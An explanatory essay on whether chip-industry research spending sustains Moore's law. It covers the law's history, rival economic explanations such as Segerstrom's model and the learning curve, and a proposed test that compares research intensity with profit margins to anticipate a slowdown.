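# Whether research spending sustains Moore's law, and which spending trends would signal a slowdown

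## What Moore's law measures and who pays for it

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is an electrical switch, and a chip is a small piece of silicon holding many of them, wired together. No physical law requires this pace, and many people in the industry regard it as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip firms planned around it. Keeping up the pace has taken more and more research. Whether spending on that research sustains the law, and whether its trend could warn of a slowdown, depends first on what exactly is doubling and who pays.

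### What Moore claimed

Moore's law began as an argument about cost. Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, asked in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip. At first, adding components lowers the cost of each, because they share one package. Past some point, more crowded chips have defects so often that the cost per working component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore had seen this number double roughly every year and expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, reaching about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970. According to the Computer History Museum, he based his projection on five data points.

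By 1975 Moore had co-founded Intel and his forecast had proved about right. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke down the 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959. Chips had grown about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines let manufacturers fit about 32 times as many components into a given area. Together these explain a factor of 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on wiring and on insulation between components. He thought cleverness was nearly used up and could add another factor of four at most, so he lowered the forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Most people now use "Moore's law" to mean this two-year doubling.

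Doubling every two years means growing 41% a year, because 1.41 multiplied by itself is about 2. Economists often quote this growth as a continuous rate, the number *g* for which e^(2*g*) = 2. That gives *g* = (ln 2)/2, or about 35% a year. The two figures describe the same growth, so a change from 41% to 35% is not a slowdown if only the measure has changed. Moore's original yearly doubling was growth of 100% a year, or a continuous rate of 69%.

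### Four quantities under one name

Moore counted transistors (strictly, components) per chip. This differs from transistor density, the number per unit of area, because a manufacturer can also raise the count by making the chip bigger. *Moore on Moore*, an essay in the chip-history newsletter The Chip Letter, compares a 1970s Intel processor of 20 square millimetres with a recent Apple one of 425. Careful writers still confuse the two measures. For example, *Moore's Law and Its Practical Implications*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, restates the 1965 forecast as one about transistors per square inch.

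The names of process nodes, the successive generations of manufacturing technology, are also confusing. A "130-nanometre" chip once had features 130 nanometres across, but the "5-nanometre" node has no 5-nanometre feature. On the industry roadmap that The Chip Letter cites, its neighbouring transistor gates are 48 nanometres apart and its neighbouring wires 36.

Cost per transistor is a third quantity, and it need not follow the other two. Flamm (2004), in *Moore’s Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, ties them together with an identity:

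cost per transistor = (processing cost per unit area of silicon × area of the chip) ÷ transistors on the chip

Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, which is only the divisor in cost per transistor. In Flamm's simplified history, the processing cost per unit area stays flat while the chip's area doubles and its transistor count quadruples every three years. Cost per transistor therefore halves every three years, a fall of 21% a year. If processing each unit of area becomes more expensive, cost per transistor falls more slowly or stops falling, even if the transistor count keeps rising on schedule.

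Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) reports that manufacturing cost per unit area has gone up and that cost per transistor began to level off around 2012. The chart behind that date comes from Qualcomm, which designs chips and pays others to make them. It is fair evidence of a break, but it stops in 2016 and so is poor evidence about the years since. Cost also matters to the definition of Moore's law. Intel's *Press Kit* on the law describes the transistor count as doubling "with minimal rise in cost", so a doubling that makes the chip twice as expensive would not count under that wording.

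The fourth quantity is computing performance, the source of the popular claim that something doubles every 18 months. Moore credited the figure to his Intel colleague Dave House, who reasoned that if the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years and each transistor also got faster, performance would double every 18 months. Flamm instead traces the figure to the press, which turned a quadrupling of memory chip capacity every three years into a doubling of components every 18 months. Performance does not closely track transistor count. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) cites an Intel rule of thumb that doubling the transistors in a single processor raised its speed by only about 50%.

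For decades smaller transistors were also faster, but the end of Dennard scaling stopped that. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that engineers could fit more transistors on a chip and run them faster without producing more heat, by shrinking each transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor. At the typical factor of 1.4 per generation, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, each switches 1.4 times as often, and each switching takes about a third of the energy (1 ÷ 1.4³), so the total heat stays the same. The voltage has to fall every generation, including the threshold voltage at which a transistor turns on. With a low threshold, some current leaks through transistors that are meant to be off, and lowering the threshold by another tenth of a volt multiplies the leak by about ten. As the National Research Council recounts, leakage had begun to affect the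 power use of whole chips by the 90-nanometre node, in the early 2000s, and voltages then almost stopped falling. Processors were already near 130 watts, about the most that air can cool. Faster clocks would have produced more heat, so clock speeds levelled off, and designers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, which helps only with software that can split its work among them.

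### Who does the research

Chip firms spend on the future in two ways. Research and development ("research" for short) pays engineers and scientists to work out new designs and processes. Capital spending buys factories and machines. Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, a study by the Boston Consulting Group and the industry's American trade association, put the worldwide totals for 2019 at $92 billion of research and $108 billion of capital spending, on chip sales of $412 billion. Different firms carry the two burdens:

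| Activity | Who does it | Share of research | Share of capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Design firms such as Nvidia and Qualcomm; memory makers; Intel | 53% | 13% |
| Making the chips on silicon wafers | Foundries such as TSMC; memory makers; Intel | 13% | 64% |
| Manufacturing equipment | Machine makers such as ASML | 9% | 3% |
| Design software and licensed circuit blocks | Specialist suppliers | 3% | under 1% |
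| Assembly, packaging and testing | Mostly contractors | 3% | 13% |
| Pre-competitive research | Universities, public laboratories, consortia, companies | 15–20% | not given |

Materials suppliers account for the small remainder. The last row is less certain than it looks, because Varas and colleagues had no data on basic research in chips and took the range from what leading countries spend across all fields. They also give design's share as 65% in one place, which is about what the 53% figure becomes if pre-competitive work is excluded from the total. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *The Growing Challenge of Semiconductor Design Leadership* (2022) gives design's share as "roughly half".

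On any of these figures, at least half of the industry's research spending goes into deciding what to build with the transistors. Manufacturing and equipment, which affect density most directly, received 22%, or about $20 billion. Scaling does account for some of the design spending, since a chip with more transistors takes more engineers to design. Varas and colleagues estimate that a new processor for a top smartphone can cost over $1 billion to develop. Even so, a rise in total research spending is weak evidence that transistors have become harder to shrink, because it may only mean that more companies are designing chips.

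Company accounts do not separate these activities as neatly as the table does. A foundry manufactures chips that other firms design, so nearly all its research is on process. Taiwan's TSMC is by far the largest foundry, and Stanford University puts its share of the world's advanced chip manufacturing at 90%. "Fabless" firms, which own no factories, design most logic chips, the chips that do the computing. But the firms that design memory chips mostly also make them, as Palma (2022) notes in *The Growing Challenge of Design Leadership*. Their research budgets, like Intel's, therefore combine design and process work, and outsiders cannot easily separate the two.

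SEMI (2026), the equipment suppliers' trade association, reports worldwide sales of chip-making equipment of $135.1 billion in 2025, up 15% in a year. A foundry records its spending on these machines as capital spending, but the equipment makers fund their research from that revenue. The foundry therefore pays for part of the research behind each new node when it buys machines, and its own research spending doesn't include that part. For this reason NCSES (2024), the US government's statistics centre for science and engineering, counts chip makers and chip-machinery makers as two industries, so a total for one leaves out the other.

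Firms have also pooled research in consortia. The best known, SEMATECH, grew out of American alarm at Japanese competition in the 1980s. Flamm gives its budget as $200 million a year, half from the Defense Department. The federal money ended in fiscal 1996, and the consortium later admitted foreign members. From 1992 the American industry also published roadmaps, which listed the technologies each coming node would need, set dates for them, and steered research towards those that looked likely to delay the rest. Japan had its own joint projects from the late 1970s and a rival consortium, SELETE, from the 1990s.

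Governments fund a modest share of semiconductor research, mostly in its early stages. Varas and colleagues put the US federal share of American semiconductor research at 13% in 2018, against 22% for research in all sectors. NCSES found that US semiconductor manufacturers performed $47.4 billion of research in 2021, of which $45.5 billion (96%) was company-funded. Public money may still matter more than its share suggests, because early research takes so long to reach mass production. Varas and colleagues estimate 10 to 15 years from a research paper to that stage. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips, took almost four decades. Chip density in any given year therefore depends partly on research spending from many years earlier.

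### The rising cost of a factory

Rock's law, named after the Intel investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, or grows about 19% a year. It is a rule of thumb with less data behind it than Moore's law, but factory costs are clearly rising. Varas and colleagues put a new factory for advanced logic or memory chips at about $20 billion, more than their figure for an aircraft carrier, and The Chip Letter cites a reported price of $275 million for a single lithography machine of the newest type.

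Chip sales have grown more slowly than factory prices for most of this century. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025), worldwide chip sales rose 6.8% a year from 2001 to 2024, a rate that doubles them in a little over ten years. When the price of a factory doubles in four years, fewer firms can afford to keep making the most advanced chips, and each has to sell more. By 2021, CSIS notes, Intel, Samsung and TSMC accounted for 60% of the industry's $146 billion of capital spending. The AI boom has eased this pressure for now. *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026) reports worldwide sales of $795.6 billion for 2025 and cites a projection of $1.5 trillion for 2026.

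### How the spending appears in company accounts

A made-up chip company with revenue of $100 million is enough to define the terms:

| Line | $ million | Ratio to revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | |
| Cost of making the chips | −50 | |
| Gross profit | 50 | Gross margin: 50% |
| Research and development | −20 | Research intensity: 20% |
| Overheads (sales, administration) | −10 | |
| Operating profit | 20 | Operating margin: 20% |

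Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product, and the company pays for research out of it. Operating margin is the share left after also subtracting research and overheads. If this company's research spending rises to $30 million and nothing else changes, its research intensity rises to 30% and its operating margin falls to 10%.

Capital spending has no line in the table. Suppose the company also buys a $25 million machine that will last five years. Its accountants record $5 million of depreciation each year, most of which goes into the cost of making chips. Research spending therefore lowers operating profit at once, while spending on machinery lowers gross margin over several years. A fabless firm's accounts list neither the machine nor the process research. The firm pays for both through the price of the wafers it buys, so a foundry's rising costs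 can show up as a lower gross margin at the fabless firm.

Research intensity is research spending divided by sales, so a change in either can change it. It jumped in 2001 and 2002 because American chip firms' sales collapsed while their research spending did not. More recently, it fell from 22% in 2024 to 18% in 2025 because sales grew faster than research spending. US firms' research spending rose by a tenth, from $70.0 billion to a record $76.8 billion, while their sales rose from $318.2 billion to $425 billion. The 2024 figures are from the Semiconductor Industry Association, and the 2025 figures are from LaRocca.

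## The argument that firms fund just enough research, and its rivals

The just-enough argument is the claim that chip firms set research spending at the level needed to keep Moore's law on schedule, and no higher. The schedule here is for transistor density: a new process node, with about twice as many transistors per unit of area, every two or three years. If the claim is true, research spending shows how hard the next node is, and spending that firms can no longer afford gives warning of a slip. The reasoning goes as follows:

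1. Firms plan around a shared timetable, so each can predict when its rivals and suppliers will have the next node ready.
2. A firm that falls behind the timetable loses sales to rivals with denser chips.
3. A firm that runs ahead pays more for research and finds that the machines and materials it needs do not exist yet.
4. Spending more on research brings a node forward, and spending less delays it.
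5. So each firm spends what the timetable requires and stops there.

An invented example shows how this could hold spending in place. Suppose that finishing a node a month late would cost a firm $200 million in lost sales, while finishing a month early would earn it only $50 million, because few matching tools are ready. Suppose also that saving a month of development takes $60 million of extra research. Slipping by a month would save $60 million and lose $200 million. Speeding up by a month would cost $60 million and gain $50 million. The firm does neither. In general, it keeps to the schedule as long as

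gain from being a month early < cost of saving a month < loss from being a month late

If nodes get harder and saving a month of development time costs $180 million, the firm spends more and still finishes on the same date. Once the cost passes $200 million, the firm does better to accept the delay. The cost of saving a month can therefore triple without affecting density, so someone tracking only density would have no warning before a small further increase makes the node late.

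In this account, firms fund research mainly because they fear their rivals. The Shape of Code's *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* (2022) attributes a company's willingness to pay to make its own factories obsolete to its fear of losing market share. Flamm also thinks the timetable would probably not have been the most profitable one for a firm whose competitors ignored it, and that each firm kept to it because it expected the others to. The schedule could therefore break down if the leading firms all fell behind together, since each would lose fewer sales by doing so. A firm with no close rival also has less to lose by falling behind.

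One objection is that a competitive market should not allow such behaviour. In the online discussion *Why are certain trends so precisely exponential?*, started by orthonormal (2011), a contributor suggested that Intel works to maintain the trend. orthonormal replied that a firm which overspent to keep pace, or held its research back, would leave an opening for a competitor. In the example above, however, a competitor that tried to run ahead would also find no tools. But this response depends on early arrival being unprofitable, and Gordon Moore's description of the industry counts against that. He said in a 1997 interview (*Gordon E. Moore*, Scientific American) that each participant "tries to get ahead of that curve". If arriving early is very profitable, the pace is steady because firms are all competing to be first and none can get far ahead, and they are spending all they usefully can.

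### How the law became a target

Chip firms came to treat the law as a target, though perhaps later than its reputation suggests. The historian Christophe Lécuyer holds that Moore put his plot to use at Fairchild and Intel, but Moore remembered the early years differently. In *How Intel Took Moore's Law from Idea To Ideology*, Schlender (2002) asked him whether living up to the law had been an explicit goal when he co-founded Intel in 1968. Moore said that it had not driven the company in the beginning, and that Intel had really started pushing the pace only "over the last few generations of technology". Andy Grove, who ran Intel after him, said they "just took it for granted".

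Recollections from three decades later are not strong evidence, and a manager can plan from a trend line without calling it a law. But if Moore was right, transistor counts kept doubling for about twenty years before Intel deliberately aimed at the doubling, so a target did not start the trend, though it may have steadied or prolonged it.

The timetable took hold first in memory chips. DRAM, the standard type, is a grid of identical cells, and each generation held four times as much data as the one before. According to Flamm, the market came to accept a new generation every three years as normal. Moore told Scientific American that this regularity was the best thing he ever did for the Japanese semiconductor industry. Until then, the industry had seemed to move in more or less random directions, which did not suit Japan's top-down companies. Once they understood the pattern, he said, they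 could "multiply by four as well as any of us".

The contest over 64-kilobit memory chips, around 1980, shows how foreign competition made delays more damaging to firms. Most American firms tried to build in new techniques that would also prepare them for the 256-kilobit generation, and ran into delays. Japanese firms improved their proven 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years sooner. By 1983 they held three-quarters of the world DRAM market. In earlier years, when a few American firms supplied nearly everyone, such a delay would have postponed the whole generation. Because the Japanese firms had taken a different approach, the generation arrived on time and the late firms lost their customers. This is good evidence that being late is expensive. It also supports the claim that running ahead is expensive, since the American firms were late because they had attempted too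 much at once.

In the 1990s the industry wrote the timetable down in its roadmaps, which were American at first and international after 1997. The dates moved in a revealing way:

| Roadmap | Planned pace | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | A new node every three years | The 250-nanometre node came a year early |
| 1997 | Two years to the 180-nanometre node | Firms kept to the two-year pace |
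| 1999 | A return to a longer cycle | The 130-nanometre node came in 2001, two years after the 180-nanometre node |

The industry therefore beat its own timetable twice. That is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the just-enough argument, in which missing tools prevent any firm from moving faster than planned. A more careful version is still plausible, because the suppliers sped up too. SEMATECH, the American research consortium, had made shortening the time between nodes one of its aims in 1992. Flamm suggests that when a large group of chip makers announced specific targets, suppliers had good reason to believe the cycle would accelerate, and it did. He also points to growing competition from Korea and Taiwan, and doubts that anyone can separate the two causes.

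By then Intel's leaders spoke of the law as an obligation. "We don't adhere to Moore's Law for the hell of it," its chief executive Craig Barrett said in 2002, as quoted in the Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law@50*. He called it an expectation that everybody at Intel accepted, and refused to treat growing complexity as an excuse. Moore, in Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*, described the job as "putting the track ahead of the train". These statements show that managers had a target in mind, but they are weaker evidence about budgets, since a firm can announce a target and still spend whatever it can afford.

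### A model without a timetable

The economic model in Segerstrom's *Intel Economics* (1999) produces steady progress and rising research without any timetable. Segerstrom started from Intel's history. Four engineers developed the company's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, and one of them did most of the work. The 8086 of 1978 required twenty engineers. By 1998 Intel was spending $2.7 billion a year on research, 10% of its revenue. Throughout this period, transistors per chip roughly doubled every two years.

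Earlier models of this kind could not explain why Intel did research at all. In them, firms compete to improve a product, the winner takes the market, and the winner then stops inventing. The reason is that an outsider who succeeds gains a whole market, while the leader gains only the difference between its new product and its old one. Segerstrom therefore assumed that leaders know their own products best and get more from their first researchers than outsiders do. Suppose a product has already had *j* improvements. The yearly rate of success is then

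for an outsider: *A* × (researchers ÷ δ^*j*)

for the leader: *B* × (researchers ÷ δ^*j*)^β, with β less than 1

The constants *A* and *B* measure how productive the researchers are. An exponent β below 1 means each extra researcher at the leading firm adds less than the one before, which leaves room for outsiders to compete. After each improvement, a firm needs δ times as many researchers for the same chance of making the next one, and because δ is greater than 1, innovation gets progressively harder.

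The steady pace follows in three steps. If firms make *I* improvements a year, average difficulty grows at the rate (δ − 1) × *I*. The supply of workers grows at the population growth rate, *n*. Progress can hold steady only if the two rates match:

(δ − 1) × *I* = *n*, so *I* = *n* ÷ (δ − 1)

For example, if the workforce grows 2% a year and each improvement makes the next one 4% harder, then *I* = 0.02 ÷ 0.04 = 0.5, or one improvement every two years. If the pace departs from this rate, it returns to it. When firms innovate faster, difficulty grows faster than the workforce and progress slows, and the reverse happens when they innovate more slowly.

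In the model, a permanent research subsidy makes firms hire more researchers, and innovation speeds up at once. Products then get harder to improve sooner than they would have without the subsidy, and the pace of innovation gradually returns to *n* ÷ (δ − 1). The economy ends up with better products and a permanently larger share of its workers in research, but it grows no faster than before.

In Segerstrom's model, each improvement multiplies the leader's sales by δ, the same factor by which it multiplies the difficulty of the next step. Segerstrom does not dwell on this feature, but it is the most important one for the question of warning signs. Along the steady path, the leader's research spending and revenue therefore rise together, and its research intensity and gross margin stay constant. Intel could afford to spend more on research every year indefinitely. Research becomes unaffordable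 only if difficulty grows faster than sales, which the model rules out by assumption.

It also makes progress less regular than the real trend, because improvements arrive at random. An industry that averages one every two years would wait more than four years for about one improvement in seven (e^(−2) ≈ 0.14). The randomness averages out across many industries, but Moore's law concerns a single industry. A shared timetable is one possible reason chip nodes arrived more evenly.

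### Four rival explanations

The just-enough argument holds only if firms adjust their research spending to the schedule and if spending affects how fast density increases. In each rival account, at least one of these conditions is false.

A rival explanation is that firms may spend a roughly fixed share of revenue on research, whatever the next node requires. Rhines (2016), then head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, wrote that the industry's research spending tends to grow at the same rate as its revenue, whereas other industries cut the share as they mature. Publicly traded chip companies had reduced research spending in only three of the previous 25 years. The only material cuts, of close to 10%, came in 2001 and 2009, both during slumps, which fits a rule tied to revenue. But Rhines's own explanation was that keeping up with Moore's law is expensive, which is closer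 to the just-enough argument.

Firms do not strictly hold research spending to a fixed share of sales each year. American firms' research spending rose sharply as a share of sales when sales collapsed in 2001 and 2002, and fell as a share when sales surged in 2025. This could happen because firms spend what Moore's law's schedule requires, or because they adjust their budgets slowly and aim for a fixed share over several years.

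**The learning curve.** Manufacturers of many products find that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time their cumulative output doubles. In symbols,

unit cost = *a* × (cumulative output)^(−*b*)

and a *b* of 0.32 gives a 20% fall per doubling. If cumulative output itself doubles every two years, cost falls 20% every two years, and the result looks like a law of time. *Slowing Moore’s Law*, an essay on how governments might restrain chip progress, calls such curves among the more robust observations in manufacturing and notes that Korean chip production followed one.

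The learning curve is a limited rival to the just-enough argument because it concerns cost per transistor and explains little about density. Much of the learning also takes place within a single node, as a factory finds and removes the causes of defective chips. According to the same essay, if all research stopped, existing factories would cut costs somewhat further and then prices would level off. If so, production experience cannot replace research for long. Causation may also run from cost to production, since customers buy more transistors when they are cheaper.

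Some research cannot start until other work has finished. Engineers need a new machine before they can tune a process on it, and they need a working process before they can learn which designs it makes well. Extra money does not help if everyone is waiting for a result. AlanCrowe, commenting in orthonormal's discussion, compared Moore's law with the growth of older technologies such as ships, bridges and steam engines, which outgrew the previous record by 20% or 50% at a time because careful engineers do not change too much at once.

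The move from three-year to two-year nodes in the 1990s shows that three years was not the minimum. The time needed to fill a factory with a new product was not the minimum either. Moore told Schlender that Intel had cut a couple of years from the life of each generation by building its new plants as exact copies of one that already worked. A shorter minimum may still exist, and a firm close to it could raise its spending a great deal and gain nothing.

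**Physical limits.** Density may rise steadily because silicon allows it, and stop rising when silicon no longer does. Moore told IEEE Spectrum in 2015 that making things smaller improved everything, from speed to power use to reliability, an advantage he did not see in many other places. An industry without that advantage could publish roadmaps and still not achieve a doubling every two years. In 1997 he had told Scientific American that the industry might eventually "run out of gas" because materials are made of atoms.

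Clock speed shows that a self-fulfilling prophecy in chips works only within physical limits. David_Gerard, a contributor to orthonormal's discussion, noted that Intel designed its Pentium 4 for the highest possible clock rate, because the number looked good in marketing, and lost ground to AMD as a result. Heat ended the growth in clock speed soon afterwards, even though Intel had a target, a commercial motive and a large research budget. Flamm is still right that no physical law sets the pace at two years rather than three.

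The explanations differ most in what should follow a sudden change in funding that has nothing to do with how hard the next node is, such as a subsidy or a recession:

| Explanation | Funding suddenly rises | Funding suddenly falls |
|---|---|---|
| Just-enough argument | Firms keep most of the money as profit; density stays on schedule | Firms protect research and accept lower profit; density slips only if they run out of room |
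| Budget-share rule | Research rises with revenue; density speeds up if extra research helps | Research falls with revenue; density slows |
| Segerstrom's model | Progress speeds up, then returns to its old rate | Progress slows, then returns to its old rate |
| Learning curve | Cost per transistor falls no faster unless output also rises | Cost per transistor keeps falling while output grows |
| Steps in a fixed order | Density stays on schedule | Density slips only if the cut delays a step that others wait for |
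| Physical limits | Little change near the limit | Little change near the limit |

The explanations differ most in how they predict a firm would respond to a subsidy. A firm that funds just enough research would use the public money in place of its own, so total research would barely grow. Under the budget-share rule, the firm would add the public money to its usual share, and total research would grow by the full amount of the subsidy.

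### Why a steady trend does not settle it

The usual evidence for the just-enough argument is that density has kept growing steadily while research has become far more expensive. According to the American Economic Association, doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But most of the rival explanations also fit this pattern. Under the budget-share rule, research grew because chip sales grew. If steps that must happen in a fixed order set the pace, firms may have spent more and more competing with each other without speeding up progress. On the learning-curve account, sales, output and research all rose together, but the growth in output caused the density gains.

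On its own, the budget-share rule needs some luck, because revenue would have to grow about as fast as difficulty for decades. Segerstrom's model shows how the two could grow together without luck. Difficulty in the model depends on how much firms have already achieved, so a faster-growing industry would reach the harder problems sooner.

Comparing spending with progress reveals less than one might expect about whether research works. If firms spend more whenever a node proves difficult, research spending and density will look unrelated, even though the research keeps density on schedule. Similarly, a heater with a thermostat burns more fuel on cold days to keep a room at the same temperature, so someone comparing fuel use with room temperature might conclude that heating does nothing. In bad years the relation between spending and density may even look negative, because firms spend most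 when they are in trouble.

Funding changes with causes outside the technology are more informative, but the record contains few clear examples. Electronic Design's *Semiconductor R&D Spending Will Step Up After Slowing* reports that the industry's research spending grew by only 3.3% a year from 2008 to 2013 and 3.6% a year from 2013 to 2018. If each node was still getting much harder to develop, the just-enough argument implies that such slow growth should have coincided with missed dates. But the article also names mergers as a big cause of the slow growth, and two firms that merge can stop paying twice for the same research. Total spending then grows more slowly without any loss of useful work. Changes in spending also take time to affect progress. The 130-nanometre node arrived in 2001, a year in which firms cut research, but they had done most of the work for it earlier.

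Contributors to an online forum once debated whether a self-fulfilling Moore's law would mean that no technical bottleneck sets the pace. One side noted that engineers must simulate each new chip on existing computers, and proposed that the speed of those computers determines how fast chips can improve. A critic replied that if a simulation is one long chain of calculations, Moore's law should have stalled when clock speeds did, and it did not. If engineers can instead split the simulation among many computers, the critic argued, Intel could have bought more computers and gone faster. The critic concluded that simulation was not the bottleneck, and added that a self-fulfilling law seems to imply that there is none, because firms could have gone faster and chose not to.

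The defender replied that bottlenecks vary in severity. An engineer might spend 30% of the working day waiting for simulations. A firm will pay to shorten the wait only until it can meet the schedule, because in a year or two the same money will buy a computer twice as fast.

This answer seems right, and it shows that the rivals can be partly true together. A bottleneck that money can ease adds to the cost of each month of development, but a firm can still keep to its timetable as long as being late would cost more. Other bottlenecks set a minimum development time that spending cannot reduce. If the 30% figure is right, removing every wait for simulations would shorten a 24-month cycle to about 17 months, and spending more on computers would not shorten it further. While the timetable stays at 24 months, a firm has no reason to find out what its minimum is. But if the remaining work takes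 longer with each node, the minimum can reach 24 months, and the schedule will then slip even if the firm can afford to spend more.

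## How plotting research spending against margins would work as a test

If the just-enough argument is right, a chip firm's research budget reflects how hard the next node is to reach, and its profit margins limit how large that budget can grow. To run the spending-margin test, an analyst plots the firm's research spending and the most it could afford to spend, both as shares of revenue, and estimates when the lines will meet. After that point, the firm can no longer pay to keep transistor density on schedule.

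Others have used parts of this reasoning. In *The R&D Crisis*, a presentation for the market-research firm VLSI Research, Hutcheson (2005) plotted chip research against chip revenue and projected that research would become unaffordable by 2020. He judged affordability only by research's share of revenue and did not plot margins. DSHR's Blog (2018) did consider margins, but for data storage. Competition from flash memory was squeezing hard-disk makers' profits, even though only two or three makers remained. The blog concluded that neither the hard-disk nor the flash business could afford the extra research needed to keep storage density growing at its old rate.

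### The formula and a worked example

Research intensity is *r* = *R* ÷ *S*, where *R* is research spending and *S* is revenue. Suppose the research needed to stay on schedule grows at a yearly rate *h*, and revenue grows at a rate *s*. Then

*r* next year = *r* this year × (1 + *h*) ÷ (1 + *s*)

Research intensity rises whenever *h* is larger than *s*. The ceiling comes from the income statement:

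ceiling on *r* = gross margin − overheads − operating margin that investors require

If research goes above this ceiling, investors earn less than they will accept, and they press managers to cut. The time left is

years to the ceiling = ln(ceiling ÷ *r*) ÷ ln((1 + *h*) ÷ (1 + *s*))

A hypothetical firm spends 14% of its revenue on research. The research spending it needs grows 12% a year, while its revenue grows 6%. Its gross margin is 50%, its overheads take 10% of revenue, and its investors require an operating margin of 20%. The ceiling on research spending is therefore 50 − 10 − 20 = 20% of revenue. Research's share of revenue, *r*, grows by a factor of 1.12 ÷ 1.06, or about 1.057, each year, so the firm reaches the ceiling in about 6.5 years.

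That figure depends heavily on the operating margin investors require, which no company publishes. A required margin of 15% puts the ceiling at 25% and gives the firm about 10.5 years, while a required margin of 25% gives it little more than one year. The estimate also assumes that the ceiling stays constant. If gross margin falls by one point a year while everything else follows the example, the lines meet after a little over three years.

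The gap between *r* and the ceiling is the firm's actual operating margin minus the one investors require. In the example, it starts at 26 − 20 = 6 points. An analyst could therefore measure the gap without looking at research spending, but research spending shows why the gap changes. A falling operating margin is evidence that the schedule itself is becoming unaffordable only if it is falling because research is taking more of the firm's revenue, rather than because of a price war, for example.

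At the ceiling, research spending can grow no faster than revenue. In the example, it grows 6% a year when staying on schedule requires 12%, so the next nodes come late. Hutcheson pointed out that this delay could reinforce itself, because slower progress would make new chips less attractive, revenue would grow more slowly, and firms would have to hold back research further. In the formula, *s* falls just when the firm most needs it to rise. He also suggested a way to lower *h*, which is to make research more efficient, for example by pooling work in consortia.

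### How a boom or a slump distorts the ratio

Now suppose the same firm's revenue grows 15% a year instead of 6%, while the research it needs still grows 12%:

| Year | Research needed ($ million) | Revenue at 6% growth ($ million) | *r* | Revenue at 15% growth ($ million) | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 100 | 14.0% | 100 | 14.0% |
| 3 | 19.7 | 119 | 16.5% | 152 | 12.9% |
| 5 | 24.7 | 134 | 18.4% | 201 | 12.3% |
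| 7 | 31.0 | 150 | 20.6% | 266 | 11.6% |

In the boom, *r* falls to about 12.3% in five years. The fall correctly shows that the firm can afford its research more comfortably, but it wrongly suggests that research is getting easier. If the boom ends after five years and revenue drops by about a third, back to where 6% growth would have put it, *r* jumps to 18.4%. The firm is then about a year and a half from its ceiling, which the ratio did not indicate during the boom. The fall in American firms' research intensity in 2025, when their research spending still grew by a tenth, is ambiguous in the same way.

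A slump causes the opposite error. Worldwide chip sales fell from $204 billion in 2000 to $139 billion in 2001, according to Kiel University's *Money, Markets, and Management*. If a firm's sales had fallen in proportion and its research budget had stayed the same, its *r* would have risen from 14% to 20.5% in one year. That is above the ceiling in the example, even though the next node was no harder to develop than before.

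Averaging over several years helps. If such a firm had two years of sales at the 2000 level and then the slump, its research spending over all three years would be 15.7% of its revenue. But averaging also delays a real warning by a year or more, which matters when the warning may give only a few years' notice. A simpler precaution is to plot *R* and *S* separately beside the ratio to show which of them moved.

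### Reading the plot

Four patterns cover most of what the plot can show. "Margin" here means gross margin.

| Pattern | Reading if firms fund just enough research | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| *r* rises, margin steady | The schedule is getting harder to afford, and the formula gives a rough date for the limit | A sales slump; more spending on chip design |
| *r* rises, margin falls | The limit is approaching from both sides, so the warning is more urgent | A price war; depreciation on new factories |
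| *r* flat, progress slows | The firm has reached its ceiling, provided *r* rose to it beforehand | Budget-share rule; physical limits; steps that money cannot hurry |
| Margin rises, *r* falls | The schedule is affordable for now, though research may still be getting harder | A sales boom; weak competition; slower depreciation |

A flat *r* is the hardest pattern to interpret. Suppose density falls behind schedule while a firm's research intensity is 14% and its ceiling is 20%. The just-enough argument cannot easily explain this, because the firm could have spent another six points of revenue on research and had a strong reason to do so. Either something other than affordability held it back, or investors required a higher margin than the analyst assumed. The second possibility weakens the test, because an analyst can always defend the argument afterwards by lowering the assumed ceiling.

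The budget-share rule would make the plot useless as a warning. Under that rule, the example firm spends 14% of revenue on research every year, regardless of what the next node requires. Its revenue grows 6% a year, so its research budget reaches $18.7 million in year five. Staying on schedule would take $24.7 million that year, so the firm is funding about three-quarters of the work. Density has been falling behind schedule since the first year, yet *r* is still 14% and the operating margin is still 26%.

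Rhines (2019), in *Predicting Semiconductor Business Trends After Moore's Law*, maintains that the industry's economics and technology can be used to predict its direction. But he also observes that research spending grows in step with revenue, which limits what plotting it against margins could predict. When research is a stable share of revenue, an analyst can forecast research budgets from sales but cannot tell from that share whether the budgets are enough. Segerstrom's model raises the same difficulty, because research and revenue grow together in it and *r* never approaches a ceiling.

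The two accounts predict different patterns in density and *r*. If firms fund just enough research, density should stay on schedule while *r* rises, then slip fairly suddenly once *r* stops rising. If they follow the budget-share rule and the required spending grows faster than revenue, density growth should slow gradually from the start, and *r* should not rise.

### Which firms to count

Which firms are counted can change the direction of the trend. The blog Nintil notes that the economists who estimated the eighteenfold rise in chip research tried several sets of firms, including Intel alone. Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again* plots Intel's research spending beside a world total that includes equipment makers. Both choices are reasonable for measuring research effort, but an affordability test has to match each research budget to the revenue that pays for it.

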